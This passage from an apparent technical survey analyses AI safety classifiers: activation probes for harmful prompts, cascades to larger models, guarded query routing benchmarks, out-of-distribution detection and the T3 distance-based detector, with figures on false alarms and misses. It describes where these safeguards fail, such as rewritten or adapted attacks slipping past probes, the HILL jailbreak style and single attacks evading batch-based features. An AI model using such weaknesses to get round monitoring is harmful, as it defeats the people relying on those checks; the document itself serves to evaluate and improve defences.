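But the threshold doesn't show how likely a refused exchange is to be harmful. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches all of them. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it refuses five exchanges in 10,000, so 80% of its refusals are false alarms. If harmful exchanges are ten times rarer and the refusal rate is the same, 98% are false alarms. Without these probabilities, the operator can't apply Elkan's cost rule and has to decide separately whether 0.1% is the right balance between false alarms and misses.

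The refusal rate can also change with the traffic. The previous generation and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Those drops were harmless, but the rate can also rise. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 1.8% of the harmless text used to set its threshold, but 26% of the harmless prompts in another benchmark. The benchmark sample had only 100 prompts, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

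The probe's extra flags on scientific requests matter because a low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. If 1% of exchanges are about biology and the filter refuses 5% of those and nothing else, the overall refusal rate is 0.05%, but a biology student would have one in 20 of their biology questions refused. The operator has to measure the rate separately for subjects like biology to detect this.

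### Google's probes on unfamiliar conversations

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well probes work on conversations unlike their training data. The probes use activations from a single layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They were trained mostly on short prompts. The tests included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

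| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
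| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The plain linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. If 900,000 harmless tokens each have a logit of −2 and a harmful request adds 200 tokens with a logit of 6, the average only rises from −2 to −1.998. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but the rest of a long prompt still diluted the signal.

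Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to produce one high score. One such probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

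Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The better design achieved similar results on long prompts without those extra resources. Neither approach helped much with rewritten attacks, and the selected probe still missed 42.5% of them.

The choice of threshold also affected these results. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. At first they gave misses a weight of 1 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, but this led to so many misses that they raised the weight of misses to 5. The change cut the selected probe's miss rate on rewritten attacks from 69.6% to 42.5%, but raised its false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

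A cascade that passed uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped. It had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, while passing on only a small share of prompts (8% in one part of the paper, about 3% in another). The error bars overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the cascade clearly uses less computation than running Flash on every prompt.

These results don't show how Anthropic's probe would perform on the same data. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that use every layer, and they examined only prompts. The linear probe that scores a conversation by its highest running average, which is based on an earlier Anthropic design, flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its developers trained it on plain averages and applied the running average only afterwards, whereas the newer Anthropic probe also smooths its scores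 during training.

### The case against a probe used alone

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. Pona and colleagues are more sceptical, citing evidence that probes can rely on features that only happened to accompany harm in the training data, and that attackers can disguise the activations.

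*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found signs of both problems. A probe on an early layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting the topic or source of a text. A probe on a middle layer detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933. It blocked 89% of plainly harmful prompts but none of the prompts that attackers had adapted to the defences.

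Like the language-model judge in Biswas's test, a probe can rank cases well but classify them unreliably. Pona and colleagues trained several probes on synthetic conversations to recognize high-stakes situations, then tested them on four other datasets, each split evenly between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. Two of the probes had the same AUROC, 0.810, but one classified 70% of cases correctly and the other only 59%. The less accurate probe probably just needed a new threshold.

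A cascade that passes on only uncertain cases misses the probe's confident errors. In one example, a user asks how to damage someone's car, and the probe gives almost no probability to the correct label, "high-stakes". A larger model classifies this case correctly, but the cascade would not have sent it the conversation. Anthropic's cascade has a similar weakness, because it escalates only exchanges with high probe scores.

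Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict how much the larger model would improve on the first probe's answer. When the cascade could send at most 35% of cases to the larger model, choosing them this way raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over choosing the most uncertain ones. But both probes read the same activations, so a new kind of attack could mislead both.

The larger model can also be wrong. In another example, the probe correctly gave a routine medical report a 5% probability of being high-stakes, while the larger model put it at nearly 100%. Replacing the probe's score with the larger model's would make the result confidently wrong, while averaging the two probabilities gives about 53%. Averaging logits, as Anthropic does, gives more influence to the detector whose probability is closer to 0% or 100%. If the larger model's probability were 99.9%, Anthropic's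 weights would produce a combined logit of about 1.5, which is a probability of 82%.

To look for attacks that the probe misses, an operator can also send a random sample of low-scoring exchanges to the larger classifier. But if one low-scoring exchange in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten, and any that the larger classifier flagged would be mixed in with its false alarms.

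## Queries outside a router's subjects: the guarded query routing benchmark

If a company has one assistant for legal questions and another for medical ones, a router must choose between them. It must also reject queries that neither should handle, such as a harmless request for a pizza recipe, a message in an unsupported language or a racist rant. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, call this task guarded query routing and introduce a benchmark for it, GQR-Bench. The router gets training data for each of its subjects but none for anything else, because an operator can't foresee every unsuitable query.

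### Three subjects and seven kinds of outsider

The target subjects are law, finance and healthcare, each with about 9,600 training queries. The test set has 9,000 valid queries from the same three sources, plus 13,457 OOD texts from seven other datasets:

- Three English collections of toxic, offensive or hateful text, with 10,009 examples.
- Two hate-speech collections in other languages, with 329 examples in Danish and 959 in Slovak.
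- Two sets of harmless questions, 2,032 on general knowledge and 128 on machine learning.

Both foreign-language sets are hate-speech collections, so the benchmark doesn't test how a router treats a harmless question in Danish. It also has no set of harmful queries about the target subjects, so a router could send a request for help with money laundering to the finance assistant without losing points.

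Šléher and colleagues compared several kinds of router. The simplest approach is to prompt a language model to answer "Law", "Finance", "Health" or "Other". WideMLP is a small neural network that considers which words occur in a query but ignores their order, and gives each subject its own probability. It rejects a query if all three probabilities are below a threshold. ModernBERT, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, uses the same rule. FastText and the support vector machine (SVM) use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each subject, and reject a query if all three output "no". Semantic Router, a different project from the vLLM router described earlier, compares the query's embedding with the embeddings of a few sample queries for each subject.

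| Router | Valid queries routed correctly | OOD queries rejected | Combined score | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 667 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 4 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3 | 4 ms |
| Embeddings + SVM | 99.4% | 71.2% | 82.9 | 2 ms |
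| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.1 ms |
| Semantic Router | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 35 ms |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 26.4% | 99.8% | 41.7 | 47 ms |
| ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% | 33.0 | 9 ms |

Šléher and colleagues conclude that fast classifiers can replace language models for this task, since WideMLP reached 96% of the best combined score in a small fraction of the time. Results from newer models have weakened that conclusion. In the follow-up *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models. Gemma 3 27B scored 96.0, mishandling 5.3% of valid queries and accepting 2.6% of OOD ones, about a third of WideMLP's error rates. Qwen3.5 9B scored 94.6 and took about 50 milliseconds per query.

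### What the combined score hides

The combined score, called the GQR-Score, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

GQR-Score = 2 × ID × OOD / (ID + OOD)

where ID is the accuracy on valid, in-distribution queries and OOD is the share of OOD queries rejected. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low. Llama 3.2 3B rejected almost everything, so the ordinary average of its two accuracies is 63, but its GQR-Score is only 42.

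Routers with opposite faults can get similar scores. An XGBoost classifier (a form of gradient boosting) scored 81.0, routing 98.8% of valid queries correctly and rejecting 68.7% of OOD ones. In the follow-up, Mistral 7B scored 81.8, routing 69.5% of valid queries correctly and rejecting 99.3% of OOD ones. The XGBoost classifier would let many unsuitable queries through, while Mistral 7B would mishandle about three in ten valid ones.

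The score also gives both accuracies equal weight, regardless of how many queries are out of scope. If 5% are out of scope, WideMLP mishandles 15.2% of all queries at a threshold of 0.99 but only 7.3% at 0.75. WideMLP scores higher at 0.99, but for this traffic that threshold is better only if accepting an unsuitable query is at least ten times as bad as mishandling a valid one. The score also counts rejecting a medical question the same as sending it to the legal assistant.

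Finally, the OOD accuracy is a plain average over the seven datasets, so the 128 machine-learning questions count as much as the 5,935 texts in the largest set. GPT-4o-mini rejected only 45% of those 128 questions. Weighting the datasets by size would raise its OOD accuracy from 87.9% to 95.3% and widen its lead over WideMLP from about four points to seven. (The follow-up describes its own OOD accuracy as weighted by size, but the reported values match the plain average.)

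Šléher and colleagues add that a single score can't show whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge of the subject, didn't produce one of the four allowed answers, or refused to answer. They attribute the low accuracy of several small models on valid queries to the answer format. For example, Granite 4 Tiny routed only 37% of valid queries correctly, and adding worked examples to its prompt raised this to 95%. But the examples also lowered its OOD accuracy from 99.8% to 67.2%, so its earlier success at rejection came largely from rejecting nearly everything. GQR-Bench has no OOD training data, so the worked examples were probably all valid queries, which may have made the model accept too many queries.

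### Confidence far from the training data

ModernBERT accepted four fifths of the out-of-distribution texts even with a probability threshold of 0.99. High confidence is a poor sign that a text is familiar, partly because of the shape of the sigmoid.

Suppose a classifier for legal questions computes p = σ(1.5x − 3), where its only input, x, is the number of legal terms in a text. Its training texts each contained between zero and four legal terms.

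| Legal terms | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Probability of "law" | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% | 99.9994% | above 99.9999999% |

A text with 20 legal terms might be a pasted glossary with no question in it. The training data included no such text, yet the classifier gives it a higher probability than any real legal question. The same happens with many inputs. If p = σ(w · x + b), moving the input from x to x + t·w adds t‖w‖² to the logit, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. As t grows, p approaches 1, even if there are no training data in that direction.

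Moving an input at right angles to w doesn't change the probability. Adding a page of computer code to a question with four legal terms makes the text very unusual, but the probability stays at 95.3% because the classifier only counts legal terms.

Deeper networks have the same problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting direction, under a mild condition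 on the weights.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing a logit that grows without limit by a constant only delays the rise. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs have the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

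The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a maximum, and many embedding models scale every embedding to the same length, so a text router may never receive the extreme inputs used in the proof. It can still be overconfident for a second reason that doesn't depend on them.

### Sharing out all the probability

Many classifiers with more than two classes use a softmax, which turns the logits z_1 to z_K into

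p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_K))

These probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a pizza recipe gets logits of −2 for law, −7 for finance and −8 for healthcare. The softmax gives law a probability of 99%, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. Three separate sigmoids would give 12%, 0.1% and 0.03%, and the router could conclude that none of the subjects fits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, tests replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids because this removes the competition between classes.

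WideMLP and ModernBERT both use separate sigmoids, but only WideMLP rejected most OOD texts, so separate sigmoids alone aren't enough. The likely reason is the weakness seen in the cat and dog classifier from the first section. The training data covers only three subjects, so the "law" output learns to distinguish legal questions from financial and medical ones, but not from anything else. WideMLP may do better because a text with few words typical of the three subjects gives it little evidence for any of them.

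### From maximum softmax to CLINC150

Misleading confidence scores can still be useful for ranking inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating inputs as OOD when the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the most likely class, is low. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the method separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

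It worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier of newsgroup posts with 5 of the 20 subjects left out of training. It was only 0.61 for a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, with blog posts as the unfamiliar inputs.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls its method a baseline that is still hard to beat. Later methods have improved on it for images. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.816 over five sets of unfamiliar images, and ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, averaged 0.872. For text, however, *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) sorted scientific abstracts into 176 subjects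 and found no clear advantage for a newer method over the maximum softmax probability or the largest raw logit.

These early tests mostly used inputs from unrelated datasets or left-out classes, but real users ask for things that sound like what the system can do. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that includes such requests, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents (things a user may want done, such as transferring money) and 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The out-of-scope queries were hard to collect because about 31% of the ones crowd workers wrote turned out to be in scope or otherwise unusable.

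Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting out-of-scope queries. The table gives their results for BERT, the most accurate classifier on in-scope queries.

| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold on confidence | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
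| Separate yes-or-no classifier | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |

Larson and colleagues chose the threshold using validation data that included 100 out-of-scope queries, so it also depended on having such examples. The threshold was unreliable for some classifiers. When the in-scope training data was halved, the Rasa platform caught only 1% of out-of-scope queries, down from 31%.

Fine-tuned classifiers have hardly improved on this dataset since. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa with an extra class and 250 out-of-scope examples, and it detected 58.1% of the out-of-scope queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", detected 85.6%. However, it was less accurate than RoBERTa on in-scope queries (89.2% compared with 96.0%) and slower, with a median response time of 981 milliseconds compared with 2.4.

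Part of this gap comes from how readily each model rejects queries. The reported F1 scores imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, compared with 84% of Claude's. Adding a confidence threshold to RoBERTa would probably catch more out-of-scope queries but also wrongly reject more in-scope ones.

### An "other" class, a threshold or a separate detector

GQR-Bench most strongly supports an explicit "other" class when the router is a capable language model. Such a model already knows about many subjects, so it needs no out-of-scope training examples. The benchmark doesn't test an "other" class for trained classifiers because it has no out-of-scope training data. On CLINC150, the "other" class improved with more examples but still missed about 40% of out-of-scope queries.

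The "other" option seems to work better in a router than as an instruction to the assistant. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) told 20 open models to act as single-purpose assistants and refuse everything else. On average, the models failed to refuse about 12% of plain off-topic questions and most of those rewritten to look relevant. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 25% of the plain questions in English, although it rejected 88% of OOD texts as a router on GQR-Bench. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that only has to output a label can't end up answering the question.

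A confidence threshold is the fastest option, but how well it works depends heavily on the classifier. A threshold of 0.99 rejected 91% of OOD texts with WideMLP and 20% with ModernBERT. ModernBERT's accuracy on valid queries was nearly perfect, so that accuracy doesn't show how well a threshold will reject OOD texts. GQR-Bench also has no OOD validation data, so the best threshold can be identified only from the test results. An operator without such data can choose how many valid queries to reject, but has to collect out-of-scope queries to measure how many the threshold catches.

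On separate detectors, the benchmark mostly provides evidence against using a harm classifier to detect unfamiliar subjects. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flagged 93% of the texts in the largest English hate-speech set, but only 5% of the Danish texts and none of the machine-learning questions. A guard model should not flag the machine-learning questions, because they are harmless. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which can enforce written rules about subjects and languages, rejected 88% of OOD texts with GPT-4o-mini, but accepted only 73% of valid queries.

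A detector built to measure unfamiliarity can work better as the first stage of a cascade. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, measure how poorly a query's embedding can be reconstructed from patterns in the training data. When the error exceeds a threshold, a fine-tuned Llama model chooses between the fast classifier's three most likely intents and "out of scope". To train the "out of scope" option without any out-of-scope queries, they paired ordinary queries with three wrong intents. On 6,492 real user messages, sending Llama only the more uncertain ones gave an F1 score of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.850 from sending it all of them. Even with every message sent to Llama, the system caught only 70% of out-of-scope messages, and about half of its rejections were wrong.

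## Measuring distance to known safe examples: Trust The Typical

A classifier can be 99% confident about a text unlike anything in its training data, as ModernBERT was. Measuring how far a query is from stored examples avoids relying on that confidence. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses distance to detect harm. Its detector, T3, is trained on about 40,000 prompts, all of them safe, and treats anything unlike them as a potential threat. Because it needs no examples of attacks, it might catch new ones, provided that harmful requests look unusual.

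### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

The k-nearest-neighbour distance compares a query with individual examples:

d_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z is the embedding of query x, scaled to length 1, and z_(k) is the embedding of the k-th closest stored example. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.63. A single odd text among the safe examples makes everything near it look familiar when k = 1, but it would take five such texts when k = 5.

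Mahalanobis distance compares the query with the examples as a group:

D(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The formula counts a deviation as large if the examples rarely vary that much in that direction. Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first, 0.25 in the second and no correlation.

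| Query | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √(9 / 4) = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(2.25 / 0.25) = 3 |

The first query is twice as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but the second is more unusual. If the examples belong to several classes, the usual method computes an average for each class and uses the query's distance to the nearest one.

Mahalanobis distance works best if the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution, which they often don't. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the method's accuracy varied greatly between image models because the lengths of their feature vectors varied. Scaling the vectors to length 1 improved detection consistently across 44 models. Nearest-neighbour distance needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, but the system has to keep all the examples and search them for every query.

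### Subtracting the background

An embedding may have a thousand dimensions, most of which don't help recognize a particular kind of unfamiliar input. Each of these still adds about 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, with random variation. Over 1,000 independent dimensions, the total varies with a standard deviation of about 45, enough to hide an increase of 20 from one useful dimension.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, remove most of this noise by subtracting a second distance:

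RMD_k(x) = D_k(x)² − D_0(x)²

D_k is the distance to class k, and D_0 is the distance to all the training data taken together, ignoring classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the smallest value of D_k − D_0 over all classes. Useless dimensions add almost the same amount to both distances, so they cancel out in the subtraction. On CLINC150, the dataset of user requests from the previous section, using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with an off-the-shelf BERT encoder. It no longer helped after the encoder was fine-tuned on the in-scope requests, when the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative one 0.976.

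### Fine-tuning can hide unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning helped on CLINC150, where the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones in style, but it can hurt when the unfamiliar text comes from a different kind of source. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) treated newsgroup posts as familiar and sentence pairs from a reasoning test as unfamiliar. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the newsgroup posts. No sentence pairs passed with the original RoBERTa encoder, but 24.8% passed after the best of three kinds of fine-tuning.

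Before fine-tuning, the newsgroup posts formed one compact cluster, well away from the unfamiliar texts. Fine-tuning the encoder to recognize the posts' subjects split this cluster by subject, and the unfamiliar texts ended up in the gaps between the new clusters.

The result reversed when both groups came from the same news dataset but covered different subjects. Without fine-tuning, the encoder had an AUROC of only 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 with nearest neighbours. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.877 and 0.925. An encoder without fine-tuning is therefore good at telling kinds of text apart, but may miss differences in content between texts of the same kind.

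### How T3 scores a query

T3 adapts a method for images from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024). It looks at a query's neighbourhood instead of its distance from the centre, partly because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud of points is nearly empty. In a bell-shaped cloud with 1,024 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, almost every point lies at a distance of 30 to 34 from the average. A point exactly at the average would be very unusual, although its Mahalanobis distance is zero. Information theorists call the region containing nearly all the points the typical set.

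T3 works as follows:

1. Three general-purpose encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the text into an embedding of length 1.
2. During fitting, T3 randomly splits the safe prompts into two halves. One half serves as the reference set, and the other plays the part of incoming queries.
3. For each encoder, T3 computes four features of every query, which gives 12 numbers.
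4. A density model learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and the other uses a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the safe prompts.
5. In use, T3 flags a query if its 12 numbers are unlikely under the density model.

Two of the features use a ball around each reference example, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. "Precision" is 1 if the query lies in at least one ball and 0 otherwise. "Density" is the number of balls that contain the query, divided by k times the number of reference examples.

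The other two features use a ball around the query that extends to the query's k-th nearest neighbour among the other queries in the batch. "Recall" is the share of reference examples inside this ball, and "coverage" is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference example. In this section, "neighbourhood recall" means the first of these features, and "recall" alone keeps its usual meaning.

### What the 2.0% measures

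The headline result is a false positive rate of 2.0% at 95% recall on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a small guard model presented as the best baseline. Three other baselines had lower rates than DuoGuard in the same comparison. Llama Guard 3 had 70.0% when scored by its label probabilities, PolyGuard had 53.2%, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, had 51.7%.

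The rate also seems to be mislabelled. Ganguly and colleagues define it as the share of safe prompts flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones. Their numbers instead fit the measure Uppaal and colleagues use, which is the share of harmful texts that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of the safe ones. For example, one T3 test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts had a reported rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts.

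The F1 scores support the same conclusion. In a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, five weak baselines have an F1 of 0.833. A detector that accepts everything gets exactly this score if safe prompts are the positive class. If toxic prompts were the positive class, flagging everything would give 0.444.

On this reading, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive tweets while flagging 5% of safe prompts, and the reductions in false alarms that the paper claims are actually reductions in misses. The result is still strong, but a 5% false positive rate would be too high for many public services. The table uses this reading and gives results for the SVM version of T3. The guard column shows whichever guard model or moderation service had the fewest misses, and the last column shows results for plain nearest-neighbour distance.

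| Harmful texts | Missed by T3 | Missed by best guard | AUROC, T3 | AUROC, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) | 0.994 | 0.803 |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) | 0.991 | 0.772 |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) | 0.968 | 0.800 |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) | 0.958 | 0.425 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) | 0.862 | 0.672 |
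| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) | 0.810 | 0.560 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68.0% | 78.0% (PolyGuard) | 0.759 | 0.379 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) | 0.608 | 0.221 |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) | 0.580 | 0.450 |

The first three sets contain posts and comments from social media and news sites, and the other six contain mainly requests to a chatbot. Random guessing would miss 95%, so T3 was only slightly better than chance on BeaverTails and XSTest.

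The safe set probably makes the guards look worse than they are. A quarter of it comes from hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations that Anthropic published for training models on human preferences. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that even its "safe" examples contain a lot of toxic text. If a fifth of the examples from hh-rlhf are harmful, they make up 5% of the safe set, and a guard that correctly flags them uses up its 5% false-alarm allowance without making a mistake. T3 doesn't have this problem because it learned from the same collection that such text is normal.

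### Harmful texts or different texts

T3 could do well on OffensEval by recognizing tweets rather than offensiveness, because the offensive texts are tweets and the safe ones are mostly instructions to a chatbot. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, an encoder with no safety training separated newsgroup posts from sentences in film reviews with an AUROC of 1.000, and neither group was chosen for being harmful.

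The OffensEval test takes its safe texts only from the instruction collections, so it can't show whether T3 is detecting harm or the format of tweets. Testing T3 on harmless tweets would show which. If it flagged 90% of them as well, it would be detecting the format, while a rate of 5% would make the claim about harm much stronger.

The multilingual results have the same gap. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the SVM version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 to 0.993. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves a similar geometric trace in all languages. T3's score in English was just as high, so it wasn't only detecting foreign languages. But for German or Korean, a detector fitted on English text could get the same score by flagging everything in that language. Before using T3 for German speakers,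 an operator would need to know how many ordinary German questions it flags.

In another test, on WildGuardMix, the labels favoured a detector of unusual text because the evaluation counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either harmful or adversarial. Flagging a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak therefore counted as correct. T3 had the best results on this test too, but still missed 37% of the human-labelled examples.

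The OR-Bench test is fairer in one respect, because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same collection. The safe prompts sound risky, and many models wrongly refuse them. The SVM version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, slightly above DuoGuard's 0.931 and well above the 0.790 of CIDER, a nearest-neighbour method. This result is the best evidence that T3 can detect more than the format of a text.

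However, T3 learned from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts for this test, while the guard models were used unmodified. An operator without such a closely matched set of safe prompts might get much worse results. The test also provides little evidence about reducing over-refusal, since the reported rates are again the shares of toxic prompts missed. At a threshold that refuses 5% of the harmless prompts, the two versions of T3 missed 22% and 25% of the toxic ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 15%, and its reported scores imply that it refused about 7% of the harmless prompts.

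### Harmful requests in ordinary language

Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must deviate from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for meaningless suffixes or encoded text, but a person who wants help with something harmful can ask in normal language, as a stalker could with the front-door question from the first section.

The simple distances did worse than chance on such requests. On BeaverTails, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.221 and Mahalanobis distance 0.252, so the harmful prompts usually looked more typical than the held-out safe ones. One likely reason is that the safe collections cover a wide range, including code, long documents and unusual creative tasks, while many harmful requests are short questions in plain English. Reversing the score would improve the AUROC, but the detector would then treat ordinary questions as suspicious.

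T3 did much better than these distances but still did poorly. The hh-rlhf evaluation treated the replies that people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method scored close to chance on it. The two replies in a pair often differ by only a few words, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

T3's result on HILL seems to contradict this pattern. HILL is a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, such as asking for an explanation of a reaction for a chemistry course. T3 caught 44 of 46 HILL prompts, and Trust The Typical suggests that the way these prompts express harmful intent is unusual. But T3 learned what is safe from 1,250 prompts in a general instruction collection, which may contain few questions in this style. Testing T3 on harmless student questions would show whether it reacted to the intent or the style. With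 only 46 attacks, the true miss rate could also be as high as 15%.

### A query's score depends on its batch

Neighbourhood recall and coverage depend on which other queries arrive at the same time. Suppose the embeddings are points on a line, the reference examples are at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and k = 1. An ordinary query is at 2.5 and an attack is at 9.

| Query | Other queries in the batch | Precision | Density | Neighbourhood recall | Coverage |
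|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.5 | 3.2, 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ordinary, 2.5 | 2.6, 3.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, 9 | 2.5, 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Attack, 9 | 2.5, 3.2, 9.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attack is the only one in the batch, its nearest neighbour is the query at 3.2, so its ball is large enough to include a reference example and both batch features look normal. The attack looks unusual on these features only when a similar attack is in the same batch. An ordinary query also looks suspicious on them if another user sends nearly the same question.

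A benchmark with hundreds or thousands of similar attacks is thus a favourable setting for T3. In a comparison on four datasets, T3 missed at most 1.6% of harmful texts with all four features, but 21% to 35% with precision and density alone, without the two batch features. An operator who scores one query at a time can't compute the batch features and should expect a miss rate closer to the higher range.

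*Forte* acknowledges that these features make the method a test that compares two samples. It argues that this is usually not a problem because real data mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a chatbot's traffic, a coordinated campaign that sends thousands of near-copies would stand out, but comparing samples would not help detect a single new attack among ordinary queries.

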